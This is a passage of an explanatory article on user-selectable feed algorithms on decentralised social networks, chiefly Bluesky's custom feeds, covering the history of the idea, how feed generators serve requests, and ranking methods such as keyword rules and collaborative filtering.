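# User-selectable recommendation algorithms on decentralised social networks

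## What a feed algorithm is and where the idea of choosing one came from

A feed is the ordered list of posts that a social media app shows a user. A ranking algorithm is the set of rules, or the statistical model, that selects and orders those posts. On most large networks, one company owns the app and writes the ranking algorithm, and users have little say in it beyond choosing whom to follow. Some newer networks let users choose the ranking algorithm from a catalogue that anyone can add to. The largest working example is Bluesky, a network for short public posts like Twitter (now X).

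*Bluesky this week* (2026), a weekly count by the independent tracker bskycheck, gives 25,016,414 posts for 9–15 November 2026, or about 3.6 million a day. Nobody reads more than a small fraction of these, so some kind of selection is unavoidable, and the ranking algorithm determines which posts a user sees.

### Collecting, scoring and adjusting

A ranking algorithm typically works in three stages. First, it collects a few hundred or a few thousand candidate posts from the whole network, such as recent posts by accounts the user follows or posts that contain a certain word. Next, it scores each candidate. Finally, it adjusts the order of the whole list, because posts that each deserve a high place can still make a poor list together, for example if six in a row are by the same author or many cover the same news story.

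Large platforms keep most details of their feed algorithms private. In *Testifying at the Senate about A.I.-Selected Content on the Internet*, the software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram (2019) described how such systems usually work. Software reduces each item and each person to a set of numerical features, often makes a rough first ranking, and then uses a program learned from examples to produce the final one. Someone has to define the "best" item for that program to show, and Wolfram pointed out that no fundamental principle determines the definition. In practice, "best" has usually meant whatever gets the most clicks, or the most revenue from clicks.

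Engagement ranking orders posts by how likely the user is to like, share, reply to or click on them, and the company decides how much weight each action gets. In an invented example, a model gives a user a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, and a 4% chance of liking post B and a 5% chance of replying to it. If the company treats a reply as worth ten likes, A scores 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 and B scores 0.04 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.54, so B ranks higher. If a reply counts the same as a like, A ranks higher, by 0.11 to 0.09.

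A reverse-chronological feed omits nearly all of this. It takes posts from followed accounts as candidates, scores them by time of posting, and makes no adjustments.

Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues (2024) criticise both kinds of feed in *Bluesky and the AT Protocol*. They object to opaque, centrally controlled algorithms that put engagement first, for instance by promoting controversial posts. (In the example above, a post that starts an argument collects replies.) They also object that the reverse-chronological feed has little to offer new users who follow only a few accounts, and that anyone who follows a person for one topic gets that person's posts on every other topic too. It also favours accounts that post often, since an account that posts fifty times a day takes fifty places. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked for Bluesky, so these criticisms come from a competitor, and the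 paper presents them as beliefs rather than measurements.

### What "decentralised" means

Running a social network involves at least three jobs: storing accounts and posts, indexing them, and ranking them. Indexing means gathering posts from wherever they are stored so that an app can count likes, assemble a thread of replies or find everything on a topic. A company like Meta or X does all of these jobs itself. A network is decentralised to the extent that different parties can do them and users can move from one party to another. The word "decentralised" is not very informative on its own, because a network can open up one job and not the others.

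Mastodon, probably the best-known decentralised network before Bluesky, spreads storage across servers run by independent operators. The servers exchange posts through an open standard called ActivityPub, and each new user picks one to join. The choice matters because the server's name becomes part of the username, which changes if the user moves, and because an administrator can block all contact with another server. Mastodon has no index of the whole network, so two people on different servers may see different replies under the same post. It ranks posts in reverse-chronological order and advertises "no algorithms or ads to waste your time". Storage is also less spread out than the design allows, and *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) describes a pull towards centralisation from the few servers that host many users and popular posts.

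Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, an open set of rules by which Bluesky and related apps store, publish and exchange data. A personal data server stores a user's posts, likes and follows, and an indexing layer collects the contents of all those servers. Separate servers called feed generators, which anyone may run, rank posts, and each returns the list of posts for one custom feed. Users can change provider for any of these services and keep their username, posts and followers.

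In practice, the company Bluesky Social PBC still operated most of the indexing when Kleppmann and colleagues described the design in 2024, and people still mostly use the company's servers. In the November week above, bskycheck recorded 138,076 new accounts, of which 4,357, or about 3%, used an independent host. Kleppmann and colleagues still call the network decentralised because it offers "credible exit", meaning that others can step in with the same data and protocols if the company fails or loses its users' trust.

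How credible an exit is depends partly on what it would cost. A personal data server for a few people can run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. Keeping a live copy of everyone's data is harder. Kleppmann and colleagues cite a cost of $153 a month in July 2024, when the network had 6 million users, excluding the computing needed to build an index and serve it to apps. The network now has eight times as many accounts. Outsiders' most visible contribution has been to ranking, with tens of thousands of custom feeds by late 2024. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026), an account of a science communication platform on the same protocol, lists feed generators and data hosting among the parts that people can already run independently of the company.

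The number of people this concerns depends on whether one counts accounts or active users. bskycheck's daily updated page *Bluesky statistics* showed 48,007,359 accounts on 2 December 2026. Bluesky's *2025 Transparency Report Overview* reports that the network grew from 25 million to 41 million users over 2025. Activity, however, has fallen. A TechCrunch report, discussed on Slashdot under the heading *Bluesky's Active User Base Shrinks 52% Over 18 Months*, cites estimates from Similarweb, an outside firm that tracks app use. Similarweb put the mobile app's monthly active users at 10.4 million in June 2026. The quarterly average fell from about 22.1 million in late 2024 to 10.7 million in the second quarter of 2026.

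Similarweb's daily figure for July was around 3 million, about double the 1.43 million active accounts that bskycheck lists for what appears to be a single day. The most likely reason is that a tracker using public data counts only accounts that post, like or follow, and misses people who just read. Readers matter at least as much in a study of feeds, so the true audience is probably closer to the higher number, but neither source is enough to confirm this.

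### From a Senate hearing to a marketplace of algorithms

The idea of letting users choose their own ranking predates Bluesky's app, and several people reached it from different starting points within about eighteen months.

Wolfram arrived at the idea while preparing to speak at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 25 June 2019, *Optimizing for Engagement* (2019). The subcommittee had asked him to speak partly about whether Congress should require platforms to make their algorithms transparent or explain them. He thought opening up the algorithms would not help, because a program learned from examples seldom works in a way that a person can follow as a story. He did not want to bring the senators only bad news, so he spent the last week or so before the hearing looking for something practical.

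Wolfram proposed splitting the pipeline. The platform would keep storing content, extracting features and selling advertisements. Third parties, which he called "final ranking providers", would use the features to rank the items by any method they liked and return the list for display, and users would choose among these providers. To protect privacy, the provider's program would probably run on the platform's own machines, and the platform would pay the provider a commission. Wolfram also proposed "constraint providers", who would leave the platform's ranking in place but impose conditions on the result, such as equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning items. Both arrangements required the platform's agreement. In terms of the three stages, a ranking provider takes over the scoring, while a constraint provider's role is closer to adjustment, although Wolfram would have built the constraints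 into the training of the model itself.

Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt and later joined Bluesky's board, proposed a deeper change in *Protocols, Not Platforms*, a 2019 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He argued that social networks should work like email. Someone who dislikes Gmail can switch to another provider and still write to everyone they know, which gives Google a reason to treat users well. Masnick argued that on a shared social protocol, companies and charities could offer competing interfaces and filters for the same posts. A user might choose a filter made by a civil liberties group and then change its settings.

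His main concern was moderation, meaning who decides which speech is unacceptable, and the choice of ranking was part of the same proposal. He acknowledged that most people do not want to adjust settings and that the existing platforms might be too entrenched to displace. He also noted that Usenet, an early internet discussion system that ran on an open protocol, never had an obvious source of funding.

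In December 2019 Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, announced that Twitter would fund a small independent team, called Bluesky, to find or develop an open standard for social media that Twitter would eventually use. He cited Masnick's essay in the announcement, as Masnick (2019) recounted in the magazine *Reason*.

The term that stuck, "middleware", came from political scientists. In January 2020 Stanford's Program on Democracy and the Internet convened a group under Francis Fukuyama to study the power of the big platforms. Its *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*, published that November, recommended middleware, which it defined as software and services that add "an editorial layer between the dominant internet platforms and consumers". Fukuyama told ProMarket (2020) that this layer could be thick or thin. With thick middleware, the platform becomes a "dumb pipe" and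 the middleware company supplies both the interface and the rankings. Thin middleware only labels disputed posts. He expected platforms to fight the thick version "tooth and nail", and he doubted that a market would arise without laws to make platforms open their systems and share advertising revenue. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) gave NewsGuard, a browser plug-in that rated the credibility of news sources, as its example of working middleware.

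The meaning of "middleware" has since narrowed a little. In *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) use the word for open, third-party services that users select and can combine, excluding outside tools that platforms buy for their own use. These services sit between a platform and its users and take over ranking or moderation. A custom feed on Bluesky fits this definition. It also goes further than Wolfram's scheme in one respect, since a feed generator can collect public data directly from the network and need not wait for a platform to supply prepared features.

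Twitter funded Bluesky with $13 million, and Jay Graber, who took charge of the project in August 2021, incorporated it as a separate company that October. The separation soon mattered, because Twitter cut its ties with Bluesky after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. Dorsey's plan for an established platform to adopt the open standard went no further. Bluesky instead built its own network and opened it to invited users in February 2023.

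*Algorithmic choice* (Graber, 30 March 2023) set out the new network's plan for ranking. Graber wanted to replace a single company's "master algorithm" with a "marketplace of algorithms", in which outside developers would publish feeds and users would swipe between their favourites. She replied to people who wanted no algorithm at all that even a chronological feed is a very simple algorithm. She saw the problem as a lack of transparency and control. Masnick had written about speech and Fukuyama about democracy, but Graber wrote about attention, which she called a user's most valuable resource.

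Bluesky launched custom feeds in May 2023 with six of its own. By late July, according to the company's *Algorithmic Choice with Custom Feeds* (2023), independent developers had built the vast majority of feeds on the network. Making one still took some technical skill, although an outside programmer had released a tool, SkyFeed, to make it easier. Early feeds collected posts about a Taylor Swift album, posts with a test tube emoji (for science), or only posts from people who follow each other.

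The same announcement introduced Discover, the company's own feed, which mixed posts trending across the network with posts from accounts the user followed and accounts close to those. Discover was to be a default feed, meaning that users would see it without choosing it. They could replace it with another feed, but the company observed that "defaults are still powerful", and it would continue to write Discover's algorithm.

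Supporters of letting users choose their algorithm made two claims for it. The first is that users who can pick their ranking will get feeds that serve them better than those a company picks for them. Wolfram expected this to come from competition among providers whose only job was to please users, and Graber expected it to come from giving people control of their attention. The second is that if many parties rank posts, no single company will hold so much power over what people see. This was the Stanford group's reason for proposing middleware and much of Masnick's reason for proposing protocols. Either claim could be true without the other. People might be happier with their feeds while nearly all of them stay on one company's default, or many parties might rank posts without serving users any better than before.

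## How a third-party feed reaches a user's screen

A custom feed on Bluesky runs on its operator's server, but users read it in the ordinary Bluesky app, next to the company's own feeds. The user's personal data server forwards requests for the feed, and the App View, a server in Bluesky's indexing layer, turns the response from the operator's server into complete posts.

### One request, step by step

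AT Protocol's official tutorial, *Write a Custom Feed*, shows how to build a feed called "goblin-mode" from posts that mention goblins, gremlins, wizards or chaos. Suppose someone called Alice runs this feed.

Alice first publishes a declaration record, a small public entry in her own account. It contains the feed's name, description and picture, and identifies the server that runs the feed. The record's address identifies the feed, according to AT Protocol's *Custom Feeds*. One server can therefore host many feeds, each with its own record.

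The record refers to the server by a DID (decentralised identifier), which anyone can look up to get a document with the server's current web address. Some DIDs contain a domain name and stop working if the owner loses the domain. Others are strings of characters that the owner can point to a new address. Bluesky's *Custom Feeds* suggests this second kind for feeds that are meant to last.

A user, Ben, finds the feed through Bluesky's feed search or someone's post, and pins it to the bar where he swipes between feeds. When he opens it:

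1. Ben's app sends the address of Alice's record to his personal data server, which forwards it to the App View.
2. The App View reads the record, looks up the DID and gets the address of Alice's server.
3. The App View sends Alice's server a request called getFeedSkeleton, with a token that identifies Ben.
4. Alice's server returns an ordered list of post identifiers, the "skeleton".
5. The App View adds the text, images, authors' names and like counts (developers call this hydration) and sends the result back to Ben.

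With made-up identifiers, the request looks like this:

```
GET /xrpc/app.bsky.feed.getFeedSkeleton
    ?feed=at://did:example:alice/app.bsky.feed.generator/goblin-mode
    &limit=3
Authorization: Bearer (token signed with Ben's key)
Accept-Language: en
```

And the reply:

```
{
  "feed": [
    { "post": "at://did:example:carol/app.bsky.feed.post/111" },
    { "post": "at://did:example:dev/app.bsky.feed.post/222" },
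    { "post": "at://did:example:erin/app.bsky.feed.post/333" }
  ],
  "cursor": "1796083200000",
  "reqId": "a81f"
}
```

The `feed` field in the request specifies which of the feeds on Alice's server to return. The `limit` is the number of posts, which defaults to 50 and cannot exceed 100, according to the copy of the definition in pub.dev's *appBskyFeedGetFeedSkeleton top-level constant*. The language line lets a generator filter or rank posts by language. The optional `reqId` labels this reply, and the app can send the label back later with Ben's reactions to the posts.

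The `cursor` marks where a page of the feed ends. When Ben reaches the end of the list, the App View sends the cursor back to Alice's server to get the next page. Operators can choose any format for it, but some formats skip or repeat posts. The tutorial's server uses the time at which it stored the last post on the page, and starts the next page with the first older post. If it stored two posts in the same millisecond and the page ends between them, Ben never sees the second. Bluesky recommends adding the post's identifier to the time so that every cursor is unique. *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) describes a feed of posts about academic papers that instead uses a position in a stored list. This works while the list stays the same, but if two new posts appear at the top before Ben asks for the next page, he gets the last two posts from the previous page again.

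The token proves to Alice's server that the request concerns Ben. His personal data server normally holds his signing key and uses it to sign the token. In the code of one independent data server, *An atproto PDS written in Go* from the code-sharing site Tangled, the token contains the user's identifier, the service and method it is for, and an expiry time one minute ahead. Bluesky's *app.bsky.feed.getFeedSkeleton* lets each operator decide whether to require authentication. A goblin feed needs it only if the posts are personalised rather than the same for everyone.

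The token also lets the operator record who opens the feed and when. Graze, a company that hosts feeds and lets people build them without writing code, keeps data on what it served to whom. These records somewhat overstate how much people read, because Bluesky's app sometimes loads a feed in advance for a user who never looks at it. Greenwood and Garg could not distinguish these unseen loads from actual views in their own figures.

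### Where the generator gets its posts

Alice's server can answer quickly because it has collected the posts beforehand. A service called the Relay gathers updates from all known personal data servers and republishes them as one stream, the firehose, which anyone can subscribe to. Every new post, like, follow and deletion appears in it. According to Kleppmann and colleagues, the Relay discards malformed updates, illegal content and high-volume spam, but does not rank anything. The tutorial uses Jetstream, a version of the stream that is easier to process and that a subscriber can limit to certain accounts or kinds of event.

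Alice's server checks the text of each new post for her chosen words. If it finds one, it puts the post's identifier and the time at the top of its list, which holds up to 1,000 entries. It does not need to keep the text, because the App View supplies it. It removes a post when the author deletes it, edits out the matching word or deactivates the account. The list is empty when the server starts and fills as people post. According to AT Protocol's guidance, most feeds can discard anything older than 48 hours.

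Other feeds need far more data. For You, a popular custom feed, recommends posts liked by people whose past likes are similar to the user's. *Serving the for you feed* (2026), by the feed's pseudonymous operator, Spacecowboy, describes a 419-gigabyte database that covers 90 days of activity. Graze also analyses the text and images of incoming posts and compares each post with the rules of every feed it hosts. It estimates that this took about five trillion checks in a year, during which it delivered 24.5 billion posts.

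Custom feeds have an advantage over browser extensions that re-rank a feed on a platform like X, because a feed generator has access to the whole stream and can choose its own candidate posts. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* that the extensions can work only with posts that the platform's own algorithm has already selected.

The firehose carries only public actions, however, so it has no record of what people read or scroll past, or which accounts they have muted. A generator that needs other information must get it elsewhere. Paper Skygest, for example, uses Bluesky's public interface to fetch the list of accounts each user follows, but this is slow.

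### How "show less like this" gets back

If Ben likes a post in Alice's feed, she can see the like in the firehose, but not which feed he was using. If he presses "show less like this", nothing appears in the firehose. A separate Bluesky call, *app.bsky.feed.sendInteractions*, sends this kind of information back to the generator that served the post. Operators who want it must switch it on in the feed's declaration record and run a server that accepts it.

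Tangled's *Bluesky app fork with some witchin' additions*, a modified copy of Bluesky's app, collects a logged-in user's actions and sends them to the feed generator in batches, at most once every ten seconds. The batches go through the user's personal data server and bypass the App View. If the generator does not respond, the app drops the batch without retrying.

The same code limits what third-party feeds receive. They can get "show more" and "show less" requests, likes, replies, reposts, quotes, and a record of which posts appeared on the screen. Only Bluesky's own feeds also get clicks and shares. In their comments, the programmers justify the shorter list by saying that the buttons are deliberate requests, the likes and replies are public anyway, and an operator can mostly work out what a user saw from the pages the app requested. Bluesky's current version may differ from this copy,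 but Greenwood and Garg also report that the company began sending private interaction records to feed operators in October 2025.

The protocol does not specify how a generator should respond to "show less" feedback. For a feed about one subject, Suder (2025), who builds such feeds, proposed reading it as "this just doesn't belong in that feed" and using it to correct the keywords, so one person's complaint would change the feed for everybody. A personalised feed could change only that person's list, and an operator could also ignore the feedback.

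In a test of two versions of For You that ran for more than a month and ended in April 2026, Spacecowboy counted about 331,000 presses of "show less" and 85,000 of "show more". An operator who received only likes would miss most of this feedback, because scrolling past a post and disliking it look the same in the public data.

### What the operator decides and what the app decides

The operator has complete control over the list. A generator can rank posts with a complicated model or return the same few every time, and Greenwood and Garg write that Bluesky "places no constraints" on what it returns. The operator can also give different users different algorithms. Since November 2025, Paper Skygest has given a random group of its users a version that includes reposts and quotes.

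Because the reply contains only identifiers, an operator cannot add a custom notice or button to the screen. To tell users something, the operator has to publish an ordinary post and insert it in the list. Paper Skygest does this with a thread about research consent, which users see on their first five visits. Graze uses the same method for paid advertisements and for posts that operators pin to the top.

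The app handles everything after the feed generator returns its list of posts. Bluesky arranges the posts into threads, removes deleted ones and applies moderation, so the posts on the screen may differ from those in the list. If Alice's server returns a post by someone Ben has muted, the app hides it, and Alice cannot override this. This helps protect users from careless operators, but it also means that Bluesky ultimately decides what any custom feed can show in its own app.

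The company has as much influence over whether anyone finds a feed. Bluesky's app has feed search, but it gives custom feeds little prominence when new users join and has no built-in tool for making them. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 feed operators and two developers of feed-building tools, and seven of the operators wanted Bluesky to do more to help people discover feeds. One complained that the Feeds tab offers a new account "the same top feeds from two years ago", all in English and often about the United States. Another had sent thousands of messages telling people about feeds and how to set up their accounts.

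People who run feeds have an interest in more promotion, and Zhou and colleagues recruited them mainly through posts on Bluesky. But Paper Skygest's growth fits the complaint. Greenwood and Garg attribute nearly all of it to word of mouth and think Bluesky's discovery tools contributed little.

New users start with two default feeds, Discover and a reverse-chronological feed of the accounts they follow. The App View builds the second without a feed generator. A competing app on the AT Protocol could use different defaults, offer better feed search and still request Alice's feed from the same server. Outsiders can also run an App View. The protocol therefore does not reserve control over display and discovery for Bluesky, which has that control because it runs the main app.

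### When a feed fails

If Alice's server is offline, Ben gets an error. In the thread *bluesky is down at least for me*, a user of the discussion site Tildes quoted an error message about a problem "contacting the feed server", which included a request to tell the feed's owner. Another user replied that Bluesky had announced intermittent outages of its own, so the owner may not have been responsible. Ben would have no easy way to tell. Developers can get slightly more information from a call, described in Bluesky's *Custom feeds*, that reports whether a generator is online and valid.

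Slow replies are harder to deal with, especially in personalised feeds. For three quarters of Paper Skygest's users, computing recommendations takes more than six seconds, mainly because the server must first fetch the list of accounts they follow. Greenwood and Garg therefore compute each user's recommendations in advance, about every 20 minutes, and store up to 150 posts per user. The server can then answer in about 50 milliseconds. A first-time visitor gets a single post that suggests refreshing in a few seconds. If the computation breaks, regular users see old recommendations and may never notice. Greenwood and Garg built their first prototype in under two days, but it could serve only a few people at a time, and the version they launched took several months.

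Graze had a similar problem on a larger scale. Its database began to fail within 30 days of launch, as the service grew to a few million posts a day. Graze added small servers in front of the database to store the response for a busy feed and reuse it for up to 15 seconds. This worked because Graze did not personalise its feeds, so thousands of people could receive the same response. It later moved the feed data to a different database.

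Spacecowboy, a hobbyist, runs For You on a gaming computer in their living room and serves about 72,000 people a day. A battery can power the computer for four or five hours in a power cut. Spacecowboy reports that the feed was available 99.77% of the time between January and April 2026, or roughly six hours of downtime. During planned maintenance, a small rented server returns a prepared post in place of the feed. After a restart, the feed is very slow until its memory fills up again. When requests take too long, the program switches to a calculation that needs less computing power, so users may get a slightly different ranking when the feed is busy.

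Operators can also lose interest in their feeds. A keyword feed can run unattended for years, and if its server shuts down, the declaration record remains in the operator's account. In January 2026 Zhou and colleagues found records for 97,719 custom feeds, of which 9,417, or almost 10%, returned no metadata. They do not explain why. Many of these feeds probably relied on servers that have shut down, but a temporary fault would look the same, so 10% is not a reliable estimate of the share of feeds that operators have abandoned.

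Shared hosting creates a larger risk. Most operators do not run servers and rely on tools like SkyFeed, which hosted 85% of all custom feeds in 2024, according to earlier research that Zhou and colleagues cite. In March 2026 SkyFeed's developer posted that the service was struggling but still hosted more feeds than any other. If it closed, a large share of Bluesky's custom feeds would stop working at the same time. An operator could edit the declaration record to point to a new server, and the feed would keep its address and its place in users' apps. But the operator would also have to rebuild the feed's rules on the new service, which someone who had lost interest in the feed would be unlikely to do.

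### Where other networks put the choice

Mastodon has no equivalent of the feed generator. *A Herd of Young Mastodonts* (2024) describes its three chronological timelines: posts from followed accounts, posts from the user's own server, and posts from other servers connected to it through follows. Two of the three therefore depend on the server the user joined. The server's administrator also sets its moderation policy, so users who like the community but not the rules must accept both or leave. According to Zhou and colleagues (2026), users can add personal filters, but ActivityPub provides no shared layer of third-party feeds.

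Apps can do a little more. *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025) examined five popular ones. Tusky could mute a hashtag and Ice Cube marked where the user stopped reading, but only Elk changed the order of posts, by grouping replies into threads. More ambitious re-ranking on the user's device would work the same way, with the app downloading the timeline and rearranging it before display.

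When the user's device ranks the posts, nobody has to run a ranking server, and no feed operator finds out who is reading. But the device can rank only the posts that the user's server gives it. An app could move the goblin posts in Ben's timeline to the top, but it could not collect all the goblin posts on Mastodon. Ben would also need to install an app with this feature, whereas a Bluesky user only has to pin a feed.

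Nostr, another open protocol for social media, stores posts on servers called relays. Each user's app publishes to several relays and reads from several, and the relays do not exchange posts among themselves, so the choice of relays affects which posts are available to rank. The app can rank them itself or send the work to a "data vending machine". *FEDSTR* (2024) describes the general arrangement, in which a customer supplies data and pays a provider to process it, for instance to summarise a text. For a feed, the provider would recommend posts, which it could do for a fee or for free.

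Payment fits easily into Nostr's system, whereas Bluesky's feed request has no field for a price, so operators who want income have to find it elsewhere. Complete coverage is hard on Nostr, though, because a provider has to gather posts from many relays and may miss some. The user's app then has to find the recommended posts on a relay it can reach. Kleppmann and colleagues quote Nostr's creator as writing that "there are no guarantees of anything". People who worry mainly about censorship may accept this, since a person blocked by one relay can move to another.

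Farcaster, a network that uses a blockchain to register accounts, is closer to Bluesky in that a ranking service can draw on everyone's posts, because each storage server holds the state of the entire network. But the ranking is chosen at a different point. Neynar, a company that supplies software to Farcaster developers, explains in *Trending feed w/ external providers* that a developer who requests trending posts can set a field called `provider`. The options are Neynar itself, which is the default, and two outside services, OpenRank and MBD. MBD also accepts filters such as language, channel and author. According to Neynar's documentation, requests for a personalised feed also have a `provider` field.

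This is convenient for developers, who can change the ranking by changing one word and don't have to run a server. But the developer chooses the ranking, and users can choose only if the app lets them. Neynar also decides which rankings are available, and it offers only a few. On Bluesky, by contrast, an outsider can add a feed to the catalogue by publishing a record, without anyone's permission.

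Neynar's position became stronger in January 2026, when it took over Farcaster from its developer, Merkle. Rish and Manan (2026) wrote in *Neynar is acquiring Farcaster* that Neynar would maintain the protocol and run the Farcaster app, and that a significant portion of Farcaster products already ran on Neynar's infrastructure. The result resembles Wolfram's 2019 proposal, except that Wolfram wanted users to pick the ranking company.

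## Ranking methods and the settings users can change

Most custom feeds on Bluesky use simple rules. Feeds that match keywords dominate the network, according to earlier research that Zhou and colleagues cite. A few popular feeds use statistical methods closer to those of the big platforms. Newer tools, including one from Bluesky, build a feed from a written description.

### Keyword rules and approved accounts

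A keyword feed, like Alice's goblin feed, needs only the text of each post and usually shows the newest matches first.

SkyFeed, Graze and Bluesky Feed Creator let people set up a feed without programming. In SkyFeed's builder, an operator assembles a feed from blocks that each carry out one step. SkyFeed's developer said in an early AT Protocol interview that the service keeps the last seven days of posts in memory and runs the blocks on them.

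The rules can include regular expressions, a compact notation for searching text. Suppose a birdwatcher wants a feed about cranes and writes this:

```
(?i)\bcranes?\b
```

The rule accepts any post containing the word "crane" or "cranes", in upper or lower case. The `\b` marks require a whole word, so "cranesbill", a garden flower, does not count. The rule correctly accepts "Two cranes over the marsh this morning", but it also accepts "They left the crane running outside my window all night", which is about a construction crane.

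The operator of a feed about cranes (the birds) could exclude posts that contain "construction" or "building site", but the feed would then lose "A pair of cranes has nested behind the building site". The rule also misses a photo of cranes captioned "They're back!", because the caption contains none of the words it looks for. No list of words solves both problems, because tightening a rule loses some good posts and loosening it lets in bad ones.

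People can help a feed find their posts by labelling them. One operator interviewed by Zhou and colleagues runs a nature feed that looks for certain hashtags and emoji, which people can add to get a post into the feed. This works only for people who know about the feed, and the operator has to deal with spam and self-promotion.

A feed can also be limited to certain authors. ketanjoshi.co's *Greensky* describes a climate feed that takes posts only from people who have asked to join, filters them by keyword and shows them in chronological order. The operator publishes the accounts and keywords in a spreadsheet. Keywords work better with a limited set of authors, because an energy researcher who writes "grid" probably means electricity. The filter still keeps out the same researcher's posts about football. But newcomers with something useful to say do not appear until they find and fill in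 the sign-up form.

Rule-based feeds do not have to be chronological. Southern Fried Science, a marine science blog, published a walk-through of its own feed, which at first collected every post on Bluesky that said "Hello world". The writer restricted it to a list of eight current and past contributors and excluded replies. Readers could get a chronological list of eight people's posts by following them, so the writer chose the ranking formula of Hacker News, a technology discussion site. A commonly quoted version, with likes in place of votes, is:

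score = (likes − 1) ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8

A post with 20 likes after one hour scores about 2.6, and a post with 60 likes after six hours scores about 1.4. Popular posts therefore stay near the top for a while, but they all eventually drop as they age.

Users of these feeds normally can't change any settings. The operator's rules apply to everyone, and a user who dislikes them can pick another feed or build one. SkyFeed's developer planned a "remix" feature that would make building one easier by letting people copy and edit any feed with an open licence.

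A filter either keeps a post or removes it. *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) tested a Bluesky feed builder that offered weights as well as filters. A weight of +2 on a word moves posts containing that word up the feed without removing any others. Every post's score also falls as the post ages. Seven participants built feeds on subjects they cared about. They used filters for things they were certain about and weights for milder preferences, though one avoided filters almost entirely for fear of missing something. Participants usually added an exclusion right after seeing a post they did not want. Some could describe a preference in a sentence but could not find a keyword for it.

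### Collaborative filtering in the For You feed

For You uses a method called collaborative filtering, which works from likes and can ignore the text of the posts. Its public test page lists three steps:

1. Find posts the user liked.
2. Find other people who liked the same posts.
3. Show what else those people liked.

Suppose Ben and a stranger, Mia, both liked a post about bread ovens. If Mia also liked post Q, there is a path from Ben to Q through Mia. For You looks for such paths from each of Ben's 500 most recent likes. By default, it counts only people who liked the same post before Ben did, which gives more influence to people who find posts early.

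Anyone can type an account name into the test page and get recommendations for it. Because likes are public, this works for other people's accounts too, and the page lists Jay Graber's as one to try. Visitors can change the settings and compare the results, but Spacecowboy chooses the settings for the feed in the app.

One setting demotes older posts. Another boosts posts with more paths leading to them. A third, the popularity penalty, divides a post's score by the post's popularity raised to a power. The powers suggested on the page are between 0.1 and 0.5.

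A simplified example shows how much the penalty matters. Two paths lead to post Q, which has 400 likes, and one path leads to post R, which has 25. If each path is worth one point and nothing else counts, the scores are:

| Penalty | Post Q | Post R | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Q |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.72 | Q |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 | tie |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | R |

A penalty of 0.5 means dividing by the square root of the number of likes, which is 20 for Q and 5 for R. The penalty is there because almost everyone shares some likes with the people who liked a very popular post, so a path to that post is weak evidence of Ben's own taste. R has only 25 likes, and one of them came from somebody who likes the same things as Ben. But the order of the two posts changes in the middle of the suggested range, so which one comes first depends on the value somebody picks for the penalty.

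Other settings keep a few likes or a few people from dominating the list. The page can draw 500 likes at random from Ben's last 5,000, so that an evening of liking election posts does not fill his feed with politics for a week. It can also give his newest likes less weight than his oldest. A decay factor lowers the score of each additional post that reaches him through the same person, and another option spreads out posts by the same author.

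Spacecowboy tunes the feed with experiments. In the test that ended in April 2026, the new version got 5.7% more presses of "show more" and 5.2% fewer of "show less" than the old one. These improvements are small, but the buttons are a better guide than likes to whether people wanted a post, especially for an algorithm that selects posts by likes.

Collaborative filtering cannot recommend anything to a new user who has liked nothing, and it cannot recommend a new post that nobody has liked. Someone has to find and like each post in another feed before For You can recommend it. The method also treats all likes the same, although people sometimes like a friend's post out of politeness. It does not represent subjects, so Ben cannot ask for fewer posts about football. He can only press "show less" on them or stop liking them.

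Graze's feeds used to be the same for everyone, but it has since released a personalisation engine modelled on For You. The engine does For You's calculation in a different order. For each user, it works out in advance which other people have similar likes and how much weight each of them should get. When the user opens a feed, it scores each candidate post by adding up the weights of the people who liked it. The time this takes depends on the number of candidates, not on how many posts the user has ever liked.

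Each feed has its own pool of candidate posts, so an operator can combine this engine with keyword rules. For example, the rules could select posts about birds, and the engine could order them differently for each reader. New users first get a mixture of popular, trending and other posts. Once they have a few dozen likes, about 80% of the feed is personalised.

The engine also adjusts its own settings, such as how many similar users to draw on and how strongly to penalise popular posts. It tries different values and uses the successful ones more often. Success currently means a mixture of how much of the feed it could personalise, how many candidates it found and how fast it responded. None of these measures whether readers liked the result, although Graze lets operators define success differently.

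In Graze's own tests, personalised feeds got two to six times as many likes, reposts and replies as the unpersonalised sources they drew on. This mainly confirms that the engine works as intended, since an algorithm that selects posts by likes should increase likes. More than 80% of respondents to Graze's surveys said they would be likely to use the personalised feed again, which is closer to a measure of satisfaction, but Graze does not report how many people responded or how it chose them.

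### Several signals at once in MySky

MySky combines likes with other information and lets each user control the mix. Its founders are Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper on middleware. The feed was called GreenEarth until August 2026, when Stray (2026) explained in *GreenEarth is now MySky* that most people had thought it was about climate change. By then it had over 60,000 daily users, not far behind For You.

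MySky follows the three stages of collecting, scoring and adjusting, and its settings panel shows them in that order. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, show the panel with these settings for where posts come from:

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Accounts the user follows | 30% |
| Posts that those accounts liked | 20% |
| Authors and topics the user has liked before | 25% |
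| Popular posts from the whole network | 25% |

Raising one type of post's share of the feed lowers the others. Another slider sets the maximum age of posts, from a few hours to a week. A user who wants something close to a reverse-chronological feed could raise the share of posts from followed accounts and shorten the time window, while someone who follows few accounts could raise the share of popular posts.

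The next stage gives every candidate two scores. The first, for predicted engagement, comes from a standard "two-tower" model, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*, an article by Stray.

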